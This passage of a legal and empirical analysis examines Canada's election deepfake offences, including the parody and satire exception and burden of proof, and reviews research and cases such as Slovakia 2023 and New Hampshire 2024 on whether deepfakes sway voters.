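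The wording of the notice matters too. Viewers could take "Contains AI-generated content" to mean that the campaign used software to tidy up the background, and still believe that the rival made the promise. A prominent notice reading "she did not say this" would be much better evidence of good faith.

If the notice is clear enough, viewers are unlikely to mistake the picture or the voice for a real one, and that part of the case fails whatever the campaign intended. Audio recordings are harder to judge, because on a literal reading of paragraph (d) they don't have to be convincing. Suppose the campaign releases clearly labelled synthetic audio of the invented promise, hoping to convince listeners that the rival really plans to raise taxes. The result may depend on what the campaign must intend to mislead people about. If it must be the recording's authenticity, the campaign is safe. If misleading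 them about the rival's policies is enough, the campaign could be guilty despite the label.

### Investment scams and sexual deepfakes

BetaKit reports that deepfakes of Prime Minister Mark Carney on Facebook include videos promoting investments such as cryptocurrency. The scammers want viewers to believe that Carney made the video and recommends the investment, so they intend to mislead under any reading of the phrase. If they make the video appear to come from Carney's account, section 481 may also apply.

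The same scheme is ordinarily fraud under the Criminal Code. Fraud requires a dishonest act that deprives somebody of money or property, or puts it at risk, and the accused must know that this could happen. Section 480.1 doesn't require loss or risk of loss, so a prosecutor could use it against somebody who made the video even if nobody had paid yet, or if investigators couldn't connect that person to the payments.

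If victims have lost their savings, fraud better describes the wrong, and it carries a maximum of 14 years in prison when the amount exceeds $5,000. It applies whether the scammers used the face of a prime minister or a television presenter. One video can lead to both charges, but the police investigate fraud and the Commissioner investigates election offences. She might reasonably leave most of these cases to the police.

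Sexual deepfakes are covered by a separate law, Bill C-16, which also took effect as law in June 2026. Its offence protects people whether or not they are in politics, and it mainly targets sharing sexual images without consent rather than misleading viewers. It still uses a similar test of whether an image is likely to be mistaken for a real one. In an email quoted by paNOW, Rosel Kim of the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund asked whether the survivor or the police would decide if an image met that test.

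### Fake videos of stolen ballots

Some electoral fakes do not imitate a real person. Perrault gave the House committee the example of "altered videos purporting to show stolen or destroyed ballots". He later told the Senate committee that AI-generated videos of stolen ballot boxes were already appearing on social media after elections.

Such a video can fall outside all three offences. If it shows only boxes and a pair of hands, section 480.1 doesn't apply, because the video isn't an image of a protected person. If it shows a figure in an Elections Canada vest, it's unsettled whether an invented election officer counts as one. Section 481 doesn't apply either if the video is presented as a bystander's phone footage. Section 482.01 comes closest, because it covers false statements about how officials count votes and about the results. But the required intent is hard to prove if somebody posts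 the video a week after polling day to persuade people that the election was rigged, because the vote is over and the poster may have no hope of changing the outcome.

The gap is probably narrower than Perrault suggested. Someone who spreads the video during the campaign to keep voters at home intends to affect the result. Even after the vote, a person trying to have the result overturned arguably intends to affect it. The gap is clearest for people who lie about the count only to destroy trust in it.

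MacKinnon told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs on 5 May that the bill would capture malicious actors who spread false information "to undermine trust in elections". Two days later, Vandenbeld described it in similar terms to Perrault, who replied that the measure needed to "go bigger". Perrault was right about the wording, because section 482.01 requires an intention to affect the results or disrupt the conduct of an election, which is different from an intention to undermine trust.

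Perrault proposed a separate offence with what he called a double-intent requirement. The accused would have to know that the information about the electoral process was false, and spread it to undermine confidence in the election or its result. He wanted a strict test, and told the House committee that criticism of how officials run elections should remain lawful even when it rests on a false premise or conveys falsehoods. He also did not ask for a general ban on lies about parties and candidates, because politics is full of "allegations, distortions and exaggerations" and lines are hard to draw there.

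Not all senators were convinced. Julie Miville-Dechêne asked the Senate committee's witnesses why Canada needed another offence when Canadians have generally accepted election results. Perrault pointed to Brazil and the United States, where he said people had pushed such narratives to overturn results. Paula Simons, also thinking of the United States, asked how the law would distinguish a malicious campaign from "sore losers who really believe that they were wronged". Perrault answered that sincere believers would be safe because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge and purpose beyond reasonable doubt.

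Requiring knowledge of falsity would help protect sincere people from conviction, but the offence would also miss many of the most influential people who spread false claims. A defeated politician who insists that the election was stolen may believe it, or nobody may be able to prove otherwise. The person who fabricated the video would be easier to prosecute, because he knows that it is false. The second half of Perrault's test would protect critics less than he implied, because people who attack the running of an election often want to reduce public confidence in it. The law would therefore have to rely mainly on knowledge of falsity to separate them from offenders.

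Perrault ranked the offence of undermining trust in an election result, alongside labels for synthetic content, as the most important of the nine amendments he sent to Parliament. When Senator Saint-Germain raised the two proposals with MacKinnon on 27 May, MacKinnon didn't specifically object to the offence. He said the government had to be pragmatic and shouldn't adopt officials' recommendations without debating them with political actors and parliamentarians. The House committee, which had the same list from Perrault, began voting on the bill the next day. The act received royal assent three weeks later without the offence.

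## The exception for parody and satire

Under subsection 480.1(3) of the Government of Canada's text, a person is not guilty if they can "establish" that the fake, or the pose they adopted, was "manifestly" meant as parody or satire. The exception applies to all five forbidden acts, so it can protect a comedian who poses as a candidate on the telephone as well as one who generates an image of the candidate's face.

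BetaKit correctly reported that the act "carves out exemptions for parody and satire", but the protection is less automatic than that suggests. The word "establish" puts the burden of proof on the accused, and "manifestly" means that a comic purpose nobody could detect may not count.

The words "parody" and "satire" were already in the Government of Canada's wording of the offence for 2019 to 2026. But the old offence concerned only people who lied about who they were, which few comedians do to voters. The exception now has to protect anyone who makes realistic fake pictures or recordings of any of several hundred politicians as parody or satire.

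### The burden of proof

In an ordinary criminal trial the accused doesn't have to prove anything. Even a person who claims self-defence only has to point to some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt.

"Establish" normally means more than that. In *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a law under which people caught with narcotics had to "establish" that they didn't intend to sell them. The Court read the word as requiring proof on a balance of probabilities, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. (It went on to strike that burden down under the Charter, though it has upheld others.)

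Subsection (3) requires the accused to prove that a video was manifestly satire, so the defence fails if the judge thinks the chances are exactly even. If the prosecution had to prove that the video wasn't manifestly satire, the judge would acquit on the same evidence.

The burden of proving parody or satire is lighter in practice than it may seem, because it matters only after the prosecution has proved everything else, including the intent to mislead. A comedian's scripts, earlier sketches and messages to colleagues are evidence on both intent and the exception. If they leave the judge with a reasonable doubt about intent, the comedian is acquitted without having to prove parody or satire. The burden falls hardest on people who wanted to amuse their followers and fool everyone else.

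It may also deter people who are never taken to court. People who make political jokes for fun seldom keep drafts, and may have deleted their accounts by the time an investigator contacts them. A cautious satirist would save the original post with its caption, along with replies from strangers who understood that it was a joke.

Investigators find the exception difficult too. Simard told the Senate Standing Committee on Legal and Constitutional Affairs on 27 May that it was already in the act and was "challenging" because it depends on the facts and evidence in each file. Her deputy, Michael Bisson, said their office could intervene with the major platforms very quickly when information was obviously false. He said possible satire was "more delicate" and would usually take longer. A satirist who draws a complaint in the last week of a campaign may therefore not learn the outcome until after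 the vote.

### Evident to whom, and when?

The accused has to show both that the purpose was parody or satire and that this was apparent. A man who makes a deadpan video of a party leader resigning, with no sign that it is a joke, fails the second requirement even though his purpose was comic. A forger who posts believable fake confessions on an account named "Ottawa Satire" fails the first, because his purpose isn't satire.

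Subsection (3) doesn't specify who must be able to recognize the parody or satire, or whether they may consider the caption and the account that posted the image as well as the image itself. It also isn't clear whether the parody or satire must be evident when somebody makes the fake or when somebody shares it. The versions of the exception differ on this.

| Text | What must manifestly be for parody or satire |
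|---|---|
| Section 480.1, 2019 to 2026 | The representation |
| Bill C-25 as introduced, English | The image, imitation or representation |
| Bill C-25 as introduced, French | The act of posing, or the creation of the picture, imitation or recording |
| Section 480.1 now | The image, imitation, audio recording or representation |
| Section 481 now | The distribution, transmission or publication of the material |

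The French column of the first-reading bill, published by the Government of Canada, already included recordings, which only the English had left out. This supports Mohamed's description of the later House amendments as technical. The French is also more precise about time, because it protects pictures, imitations and recordings that were "manifestement créés" (manifestly created) for parody or satire. Under that wording, a court would look to the moment when somebody made the fake.

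Section 481, on misleading publications, has a parallel exception that works differently. Under the Government of Canada's text, the accused must establish that the material was "manifestly distributed, transmitted or published" as parody or satire. The difference matters mostly when someone copies a joke that another person made.

### What counts as parody or satire

The Canada Elections Act does not define "parody" or "satire". Canadian judges have discussed parody mostly in copyright cases, because since 2012 the Copyright Act has allowed people to copy protected works for parody or satire if the copying is fair.

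In *United Airlines v. Cooperstock* (2017), the Federal Court considered Untied.com, a complaints site whose design mimicked that of the airline's website. Borrowing from a European ruling, the judge held that a parody evokes an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and expresses mockery or humour. Untied.com met that definition but lost because the judge thought the copying unfair and found, under trademark law, that customers were likely to confuse the two sites. Under this ruling, a work can count as parody even if it is likely to confuse people.

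That definition fits section 480.1 awkwardly. A good deepfake isn't noticeably different from its subject in face or voice, so the difference has to be in what the subject says or does. The copyright court could also define parody generously because it could still reject abuses as unfair. Section 480.1 has no fairness test, so a judge who wants to exclude a vindictive or confusing "parody" would have to rely on the word "manifestly".

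A Quebec case, *Productions Avanti Ciné-Vidéo v. Favreau* (1999), suggests a further limit. It concerned a pornographic film that borrowed the characters of a popular television comedy. The Quebec Court of Appeal distinguished humorous imitation that comments on its source from imitation that merely exploits the source's popularity. A cryptocurrency promoter who added a comic detail to a deepfake of the prime minister would merely be exploiting the prime minister's popularity.

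Satire is broader than parody because it doesn't have to imitate anything. It ordinarily means attacking people, institutions or ideas through ridicule, exaggeration or irony. In *WIC Radio v. Simpson* (2008), a defamation case, the Supreme Court said the law must accommodate satirists and cartoonists who exaggerate a point into an outlandish caricature. The Court's description fits many political deepfakes better than the copyright definition, because the joke is often about a leader's policies rather than her mannerisms.

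In the discrimination case *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), five of the Supreme Court's nine judges rejected a claim against Mike Ward, a comedian who had mocked a young singer with a disability. They gave comedians no special immunity, but they judged the jokes as a reasonable person aware of the context would. The issue was whether the jokes would lead people to treat the singer as less than human, not whether the audience recognised them as jokes, so the case doesn't settle what "manifestly" means. A court could still sensibly ask how a reasonable person aware of the context would see a deepfake, and such a person would know that a comedy account posts comedy.

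### When the exception alone decides a case

The exception seems to add very little for most images. It applies only to obvious jokes, which viewers are unlikely to mistake for the real person and whose makers rarely intend to mislead anybody. It would matter only for a fake that is convincing and intended to mislead, yet also obviously comic.

Prank calls are the best example. In October 1995 Pierre Brassard, a Montreal radio host, called Queen Elizabeth II, claiming to be Prime Minister Jean Chrétien, and kept her talking for about 15 minutes, partly about Quebec's independence referendum. He imitated Chrétien's voice well enough to convince her, and he meant to. Chrétien led a registered party, so someone in his position would now be a protected person. Under today's law, only the exception for parody and satire could make such a call legal.

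Whether Brassard's call would qualify for the exception depends on who must recognize the satire. His radio audience knew it was a prank, but the Queen didn't. If the satire must be manifest to the person called, no successful prank call can qualify, because a prank fails when its target sees through it. A court that wanted to protect such comedy would have to consider the comedian's audience. A caller who fools voters one at a time, with nobody else listening, could not use that argument.

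A video with a late reveal raises a similar problem. For example, a convincing fake might show a party leader solemnly resigning for 50 seconds before she unzips her skin to reveal a raccoon. The maker wants viewers to believe the resignation at first, and some will stop watching before the reveal. A prosecutor could argue that the maker intended to mislead and that the image was likely to deceive. But the video as a whole is manifestly a joke, so the exception should protect the maker.

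False audio recordings are less straightforward because, on a literal reading of paragraph (d), they don't have to be convincing. On that reading, a comedian can't defend himself simply by pointing out that nobody would believe the recording. Suppose he splices the finance minister's budget speech into a confession that the minister has never understood percentages. If the offence requires an intent to mislead people about the recording's authenticity, he is safe without the exception. But if an intent to mislead about anything is enough, he could need the exception if he hopes to make listeners think the budget's figures are wrong when he knows they are right. It would probably protect him, because the recording is evidently a joke even if the belief he wants to encourage is false.

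### A satirical video that loses its caption

Suppose a comedy account posts a realistic video in which a party leader announces that hospital patients will wait for treatment in airport departure lounges, "where Canadians already expect delays". The caption reads "Finally, a plan", and the account has posted similar sketches for years. A stranger then reposts the video without the caption, describing it as "leaked from this morning's caucus meeting", and thousands of people believe it.

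The creator probably committed no offence, even without the exception. She wanted her followers to recognise the joke, and the risk that somebody might steal it doesn't show that she intended to mislead. The political scientist Chris Tenove told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Procedure and House Affairs that a person's posting history can be evidence of intent. He had in mind people who repeatedly spread falsehoods, but her long record of sketches should help show that she was joking.

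She would need the exception if investigators found that she had messaged a friend, "half the country will fall for this". If a court considers the account and caption, she has a good chance of showing that the satire was manifest. If it considers only the video, she may lose, because the leader's face and voice are convincing and the announcement is only slightly less plausible than some real ones. The later theft shouldn't affect the result, which depends on her purpose and how visible it was when she made and posted the video.

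The case against the stranger seems easy to make, because he knew the video was fake, removed the sign that it was a joke and invented a leak. Tenove told the same committee that deliberately passing off synthetic content as real could be evidence of deception. But subsection (3) describes the image and not what the accused did with it, so the stranger could argue that this image was manifestly satire when the comedian made it. The French version's reference to creation supports this argument.

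A court should reject the argument and decide whether an image is parody or satire, as well as whether it is likely to be mistaken for real, by how each accused person presented it. Otherwise, someone could pass off another person's parody as real and still rely on the exception. This reading fits the French text somewhat awkwardly, and courts resolve doubt about a penal law in favour of the accused, so the argument has some chance of success. Parliament could have avoided the problem by copying the exception in section 481, which depends on the purpose of the distribution. Under that exception, a stranger who relabels a sketch as a leak can't claim to have distributed it as satire.

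Someone other than the creator might share a parody video without its label because he finds it funny and assumes everyone will recognize it as parody. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, an American video maker, posted a mock campaign advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris and labelled it a parody. Elon Musk shared it without the label, adding "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. If someone did the same with a fake of a person protected by the Canadian offence, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he intended to mislead.

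### Memes, cartoons and attack advertisements

The news aggregator Improve the News (2026) summarised the most sweeping objection to the ban, without attributing it to anyone. The objection is that the provisions are written so broadly that they could "sweep up political memes and cartoons" and give the government power to police satire.

Politicians raised more general concerns. Conservative MP Michael Cooper, who supported much of the bill, said on 16 April that the committee should check the new offences for "unintended and harmful chilling effects" on free speech, according to openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #104 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session*. At the Senate committee, Batters asked Simard how enforcement would distinguish knowingly false information from fast-moving political commentary or satire. Her question combined two offences, because the parody exception doesn't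 cover knowingly false statements under section 482.01.

In the Senate debate of 16 June, Mohamed, the bill's Senate sponsor, gave the supporters' answer that the bill "does not prohibit opinions, criticism, advocacy, satire or parody" and instead targets deliberate efforts to deceive Canadians about the electoral process. That fairly describes section 482.01, but the deepfake ban isn't limited to that kind of deception, so satirists have to rely on the intent requirement and the exception.

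The objection is wrong about ordinary cartoons, because nobody mistakes a drawing for a photograph. It is also wrong about the most common sort of meme, a real picture with a joke written on top, because section 480.1 doesn't cover written words. The objection is stronger for realistic AI-generated memes. Someone might post a fake picture of a party leader in handcuffs, with no comment, because he finds it funny. He commits no offence if he didn't want anybody to believe it. But a prosecutor could treat the lack of any visible joke as evidence that he wanted people to believe it, and that lack would also make it hard for the person who posted it to show that the picture was manifestly satire.

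An amateur in that position has more to fear than a professional comedian with a well-known programme. Making the joke more obvious can reduce the risk, but it can also spoil deadpan satire, which depends on the audience briefly believing it.

Subsection (3) doesn't require parody or satire to be the only purpose, so an attack advertisement that ridicules a rival can qualify even if it also seeks votes. But the more the advertisement depends on viewers believing that the rival really said the words, the harder it will be for the party to establish that it was manifestly satire. Viewers can easily see the exaggeration if a rival's cloned voice promises a federal inspector at every backyard barbecue, but they may well believe a promise to raise sales tax by two points, even if the party adds comic music.

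## Do political deepfakes deceive voters?

Deepfakes of Canadian politicians circulate in large numbers, and many viewers can't tell the best ones from real footage. In experiments, a fake can damage the reputation of the politician it shows. But nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of an election, in Canada or elsewhere, and experiments disagree about whether deepfakes help politicians dismiss genuine recordings. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a fake can reach a million people without deceiving any of them. A court weighing the ban against the Charter will probably want to know how strong that evidence is.

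### The 2025 federal election

Canada voted on 28 April 2025. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *The Canadian Information Ecosystem during the 2025 Federal Election* (2025) describes in detail what voters saw online. The observatory, a research group that received some federal funding for the project, recorded 35 incidents that might have misled voters or damaged trust in the election. It rated two as moderate and none as major.

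One of the moderate incidents was a wave of fraudulent advertisements, mostly on Facebook, that imitated news stories from CBC, CTV and other Canadian outlets. They typically claimed to reveal that a party leader had kept a lucrative investment platform secret. They often used a deepfake of Mark Carney recommending the platform, or AI-generated pictures of party leaders injured or under arrest. DFRLab's *How social media shaped the 2025 Canadian election* (2025) describes seven Carney deepfakes that mimicked CBC or CTV interviews and led to scam sites. Real CBC stories could not appear on Facebook because its owner, Meta, had blocked news in Canada in response to a law requiring it to pay publishers.

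The observatory found 100 Facebook pages promoting these advertisements during the campaign and more than a hundred others in the following month, and thought it had seen only a fraction. None of the pages it checked in the last week seemed to be based in Canada. The most popular advertisement drew over 6,000 reactions, comments and shares, and the researchers estimated from this that more than 100,000 Canadians had seen it. The scammers wanted money rather than votes, though they would now probably be breaking section 480.1. If anything, their stories flattered Carney, with one headline praising his "takedown" of the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, in a debate.

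It is harder to say how many people believed them. In the observatory's survey, 24% of Canadians said they had recently come across a post or page posing as a real news outlet. Of these, 58% said they recognised it as fake immediately and 42% said they realised later. The observatory concluded that most people could spot the fakes, but noted that people who never realised they had been fooled couldn't report it. About three-quarters of 770 comments under the advertisements called them fake. The comments are also weak evidence, because a person who believes an investment advertisement is more likely to click on it than to leave a comment.

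Convincing deepfakes meant to influence voters were rare. Most fakes of politicians were jokes or political commentary, according to the observatory. The main exception was a set of AI-generated pictures, shared on X in March and April, that showed Carney with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The claim that the two men had ties drew over 19 million views on X, and a heckler raised it with Carney at a rally. But the fakes circulated alongside genuine photographs of Carney with Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell at a music festival in 2013, so the 19 million views are for the whole story, not just the fakes. Popular right-wing influencers did most to spread the claim, while accounts that looked automated or coordinated produced less than 1% of the views.

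Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, tried to measure how common deepfakes were online. They ran a detection program on images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit from the last days of the campaign and the day after the vote. The program flagged 5.9% of the images. In a test on images checked by hand, it caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. Correcting for those error rates suggests that about 6.6% of the images in the posts were fake.

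The researchers use "deepfake" for any AI-generated picture, including art, memes and altered logos. About half of these images were non-political or harmless. Flagged images received 0.5% of all views on X, and politically harmful ones 0.1%, but pictures that imitated news photographs drew more views than most other political fakes. The study covered only still images and left out Facebook, so it missed the Carney videos.

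The government's own monitors reached a similar conclusion. A panel of five senior public servants watches for threats to each federal election. It concluded that no incident it detected had a material impact, according to the Government of Canada's *Retrospective Report on the 45th General Election*. David Morrison, the deputy minister of foreign affairs and a panel member, later said that neither the panel nor the government's election-threat task force had seen any significant use of AI to interfere, according to Global News. Morrison was also one of the two officials who warned in 2026 that deepfakes would probably affect the next election.

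### What has appeared since

In its October 2025 account, the observatory found the fraudulent advertisements just as common on Facebook as they had been during the election. In June 2026 BetaKit described Facebook as "overrun" with Carney deepfakes, though it gave no count. Some had no obvious connection to fraud, including one in which Carney appears to call for a ban on cars.

In the United States, a major party has used a deepfake in its official advertising. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement by the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee in which James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, seems to speak to the camera, though he never filmed it. The American Prospect reported that the fake Talarico was "reading" social media posts that the real Talarico had written years earlier, and that the advertisement carried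 the words "AI Generated" in tiny letters.

Canadians see a lot of American political content. The disinformation researcher Marcus Kolga told Global News there was "no doubt" that official US government channels and President Trump were becoming a major source of AI-generated disinformation.

### Telling a fake from a real recording

Fakes made by the newest video generators are harder to spot than older fakes. For *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of people speaking in public and used seven generators to make 2,420 synthetic ones. They asked about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, to judge 30 clips each. Some clips came from the new collection and some from two older ones made largely by swapping faces or animating real footage. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from the two older collections, but only 52.6%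 of the new ones.

The volunteers could tell fake clips from real ones to some extent, so the researchers' description of 52.6% as "barely above chance" is too pessimistic. The volunteers labelled 24% of the real clips in the new collection as fake, whereas guessing would have produced the same rate for real and fake clips. They did no better than guessing on one generator's fakes when it started from the first frame of a real video. They caught only 25.2% of those, almost the same as the share of real clips they labelled as fake.

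The clips were silent and lasted five seconds, so viewers couldn't notice an odd voice or badly matched lip movements. They also couldn't check whether anybody else had reported the speech. But they knew they were taking a test, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook usually isn't looking for fakes.

Viewers do better when they know who the speaker is supposed to be. Participants in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) had to decide whether the person in a video was the person named, and they answered correctly for 73.3% of the fakes. That task is closer to what a voter does when watching a party leader, but participants still mistook about one fake in four for the real person.

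Voices are at least as hard to judge. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people recordings of real voices and clones made with a commercial service. Listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single recording was real or AI-generated, they identified only about 60% of the clones.

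Software doesn't yet detect deepfakes reliably. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detection programs trained on older face-manipulation videos, using a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than a coin toss. One program scored 94.3 on an older collection of videos but 49.8 on a new one, where the best program scored 69.7. Retraining a program on videos from one new generator sometimes helped a great deal, but with another generator's videos it made the program worse.

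### Changing beliefs and votes

Early experiments gave little reason to think deepfakes were especially dangerous. In a 2020 experiment described in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) showed Americans a fabricated political scandal as video, audio or text. Over 40% of a representative sample believed the deepfake scandal, but headlines and audio were just as convincing (WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*). The deepfake also made people dislike the politician more, though an ordinary attack ad had a similar effect.

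At that time a convincing deepfake took skill and money. Deepfakes have since become easier to make. The first two experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), planned in 2022 and 2023, needed two actors and face-swapping software. For the third, planned in 2024, the researchers trained an AI tool on one three-minute video of an actor telling an unrelated story, then used it to generate the whole performance. Researchers at Utah Valley University made their deepfakes over a weekend on a student's old laptop, according to TechBuzz News (2026).

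Newer experiments have produced conflicting results on whether video does more damage than text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The videos seriously damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only versions didn't. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a preregistered experiment on international politics, found that an AI-generated video did not provoke the strongest feelings compared with written versions of the same scenario, contrary to its hypothesis. That video wasn't a fake of a politician, however, so the result bears only on whether video is more powerful than text in general.

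Irish researchers measured false memories and voting intentions. In their first study, 6% of participants "remembered" an invented event after reading about it, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. The figure was 14% after a homemade audio or video deepfake and 25% after a better one from a paid service. The paid deepfake of Simon Harris, then a leading figure in Irish politics, reduced people's desire to vote for him by 23%, and an audio version reduced it by 31%. But fakes of the opposition leader, Mary Lou McDonald, had no effect on voting intentions.

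A deepfake may influence viewers even when they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a secretly filmed "confession" to bribery by a fictional official, then asked whether he was guilty on a scale from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes). In their second experiment, with 275 participants, the average answer was 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning. It was 0.62 when a notice beforehand identified the video as a deepfake, and −0.29 when noise covered the incriminating words. The warning removed a little under two-thirds of the effect. Some participants who said they knew the video was fake still relied on it.

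The set-up may partly explain this. The official didn't exist, so participants may have treated the video as a clue in a story rather than as evidence about a real man. But Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler found a similar pattern in *Beyond Credibility*, when they showed 802 people false videos of a politician. Participants didn't find the deepfake very credible, yet it still gave them false beliefs and worsened their opinion of the politician. A crude edit made without AI also produced false beliefs.

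Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported on an experiment in which deepfakes reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks didn't fully repair the damage, but most of it had faded within a week. Dan also found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage. If these results hold outside the laboratory, a deepfake released two days before the vote is much more dangerous than one released a month earlier.

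A deepfake can also persuade without inventing a scandal. The Utah researchers showed 632 Americans a real or fake video of a speaker arguing for or against a fictional ballot measure. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reports that the fakes were as persuasive as the real videos and that most viewers didn't recognise them as fake. This is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds, because viewers were responding to an argument that was the same whether a person or a computer delivered it.

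None of these experiments measured how people voted in a real election. Researchers showed participants a fake, usually once, and asked for their reaction soon afterwards. Voters in an election may never see the fake, or may see it alongside a denial and many other claims about the same politician.

### Slovakia, September 2023

Two days before Slovakia's election on 30 September 2023, the audio recording that Perrault later used as his example began to spread online. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the country's Roma minority. Both said the conversation had never taken place, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI manipulation. The timing made it harder to respond, because Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage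 in the 48 hours before the polls open. At the time, Facebook's rules on manipulated media covered video but not audio.

Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, won 18% of the vote and lost to Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, which won about 23%. Two exit polls had put Progressive Slovakia slightly ahead, and some commentators abroad soon described the election as the first swung by a deepfake.

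The gap between the exit polls and the result isn't evidence that the recording changed votes. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, so their figures would already have included any effect of the recording. The gap shows that the polls were wrong. Smer had also led many of the polls during the campaign. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who examined the case in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in 2024, found no proof that the recording decided the result. They thought that low trust in institutions and years of pro-Russian messaging, some of it from Slovak politicians, deserved more attention. The recording may have changed some votes, but nobody measured how many.

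### New Hampshire, January 2024

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It said "What a bunch of malarkey", a favourite expression of his, and told Democrats to save their vote for November, although voting in the primary didn't stop anyone from voting then. The caller ID falsely showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

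Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call and paid a New Orleans magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer had worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, whose campaign said it knew nothing about the call. Kramer later said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI.

On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone services, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law that restricts automated calls. In September it fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for imitating Biden. Lingo Telecom, a company that had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

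New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. He had argued that the primary wasn't a real election because the national Democratic Party had refused to recognise it, and that he hadn't impersonated a candidate because Biden wasn't on the ballot and the message never named him. The jury didn't have to give reasons. In a separate civil case, a federal court ordered Kramer to pay $22,500 to three voters who had received the call.

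Those defences would probably fail under section 480.1, which protects party leaders who aren't candidates, covers a cloned voice that never gives a name and requires no link to a vote.

There is no good evidence that the call affected the result. Biden won easily even though his supporters had to write his name on the ballot. Some voters may have stayed home, but the scheme was illegal whether or not they did.

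### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes may also help politicians caught on a genuine recording. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of dismissing true evidence as fake. That excuse becomes more believable as people learn more about deepfakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving a politician, and then some read a statement in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake. When the scandal was presented as text, the lie reduced opposition to the politician by 10 to 12 percentage points, the researchers report in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. Lying also helped the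 politician more than silence or an apology. It mostly failed when the scandal was on video, and it didn't reduce general trust in the media.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result with video. In early 2024 they showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with a claim that the politician had been drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either falsely called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they lied, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they apologised. The lie also made people more likely to think the video had been manipulated.

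These experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared lying with giving no response. Grohmann and colleagues compared it only with an apology, which confirms that the politician was drunk, so some of the apparent benefit of lying may reflect the harm done by confessing. This is consistent with their finding that increased suspicion of the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership scores. But the lie could also have been more effective because the German participants had no earlier knowledge of the politicians, or because they took part when deepfakes were better known.

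People can reject true recordings without a politician prompting them to. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the information environment in Sudan, describes people who treat truthful material as AI-generated. It attributes this largely to motivated reasoning, in which political loyalty affects what people are willing to believe. Volunteers in the *DF26* experiment also rejected about a quarter of the genuine clips, without any partisan reason, though the test itself had made them suspicious.

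Section 480.1 does little about any of this. A politician who falsely calls a genuine tape a deepfake hasn't posed as anyone or made an imitation. To use the offence, a prosecutor would have to stretch the wording on recordings that falsely represent "anything said" to cover a recording of the denial.

### Are cheaper lies the bigger problem?

Sceptics accept that deepfakes can deceive people but doubt that they add much to existing methods of deception. After the 2020 American election, Nieman Lab pointed out that there were many easier ways to mislead people, such as crudely editing a video or pasting a made-up quotation onto a photograph. The philosopher Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that a deepfake can manipulate a mass audience only if it is well timed and gets the attention of a distracted, divided public.

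The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from 2024 elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half the cases, and thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The Canadian evidence partly supports this view. The observatory's other moderate incident in 2025 was a surge of election fraud claims that required no deepfakes. Some people claimed that Elections Canada supplied pencils so that officials could alter ballots, and urged voters to bring a pen. In the survey, 29% of Canadians had heard that claim and 28% had heard that the election was rigged. Influential accounts' posts about fraud drew over half a million likes, and Elections Canada's corrections often reached far fewer people than the rumours.

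The main reply is that evidence from past elections quickly becomes outdated. The oldest of the seven generators in the *DF26* experiment came out in July 2025, three months after Canadians voted. The observatory itself noted that new tools that could generate matching voices had appeared just after the election, and it expected deepfakes to be more convincing by the next one. The low figures from 2025 therefore come from an election held before the tools that now fool viewers most often were available.

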